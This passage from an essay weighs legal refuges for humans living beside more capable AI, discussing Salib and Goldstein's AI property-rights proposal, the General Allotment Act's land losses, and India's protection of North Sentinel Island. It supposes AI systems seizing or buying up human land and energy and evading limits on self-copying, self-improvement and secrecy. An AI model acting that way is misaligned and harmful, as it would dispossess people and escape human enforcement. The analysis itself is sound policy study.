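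They support their argument with research on trade between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But these groups remained useful to each other and could fight back, which people might not be able to do against AI.

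One of their own historical examples shows that a profitable trade does not always restrain the stronger side. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. Many merchants disappeared, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with the rest. Portugal as a whole lost, but the Inquisition gained, and neither the king nor the nobles could do much to stop it. In the same way, one AI system might profit from seizing what people own even if AI systems as a group would lose.

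Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme fails once people have nothing AI wants. They also think AI should have no right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, because any of these could upset the balance. People would have to enforce those limits against systems that might be more capable than they are, so contracts do not remove the enforcement problem found in any institutional refuge. Salib and Goldstein's strongest point is that a rule lasts longer if the stronger party also benefits from it. A reserved occupation offers no such benefit to a company that wants to automate it.

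Property rights for AI would also let AI buy what people own. Every sale could be voluntary and benefit both parties at the time, while people's share of land and energy kept falling. The seller's children would inherit money instead of land. The United States once tried to protect a weaker group by giving its members private property, and the result shows how quickly sales can empty a refuge.

### Two places set aside by law

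By the 1880s, treaties and government orders had reserved about 138 million acres of the United States for Native American tribes, an area larger than France. Most tribes held their land in common. In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which let the government divide reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. Some supporters wanted the land for settlers. Others believed that a private title would protect Native families better than a treaty had.

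The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. It declared much of the land left over "surplus" and opened it to settlers. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for owners they judged competent. These owners could then sell, but they also had to pay land tax, and many lost their plots through debt, fraud or unpaid taxes. By 1934, when Congress stopped allotment, about 48 million acres remained.

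The tribes had lost 90 million acres, or 65% of their land, in 47 years, an average decline of about 2.2% a year. Around 60 million acres went through cessions and sales of surplus land, and individual owners lost about 27 million. The state therefore took some of the land, and some was lost under ordinary property law once people could sell their land, borrow against it and owe tax on it.

The legal boundary was clear enough, but enforcement failed because the government that had promised to keep settlers out answered to those settlers and was tempted to cross the boundary itself. Most Native Americans could not vote. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued to stop the allotment of his reservation because the tribes had not properly approved it under their treaty. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe on its own authority.

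The 1934 law also extended the limits on selling trust land indefinitely. The total has since risen to about 56 million acres, despite further losses in the 1950s when Congress ended its recognition of some tribes. This is some evidence that a refuge lasts longer if the people inside cannot sell it piece by piece. But owners who cannot sell land also find it hard to borrow against it. A similar rule for people living beside a stronger AI might stop anyone from selling the last farmland or power supply, though it might also keep people poorer for a while.

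North Sentinel Island shows that a rule can protect people who had no part in making it. Under a 1956 regulation, India bars outsiders from the island and from the sea within five kilometres of it, and patrols watch from a distance. Some outsiders still get through. In 2018 the American missionary John Allen Chau paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. Police arrested the fishermen and did not pursue the islanders. In 2025 police arrested another American who had landed briefly and left a can of cola on the beach. The islanders are isolated and have little resistance to common diseases, so even one such visit could be disastrous.

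The Sentinelese meet the condition about livelihood unusually well, since they live from their own forest and reefs and need nothing from India. Their island is small and has no natural harbour, so India gives up little by staying away. The same regulation protects tribal land on Great Nicobar, an island near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. In 2022 the Indian government approved a plan to build a container port, an airport and a new town there, which removes about 84 square kilometres from the tribal reserve.
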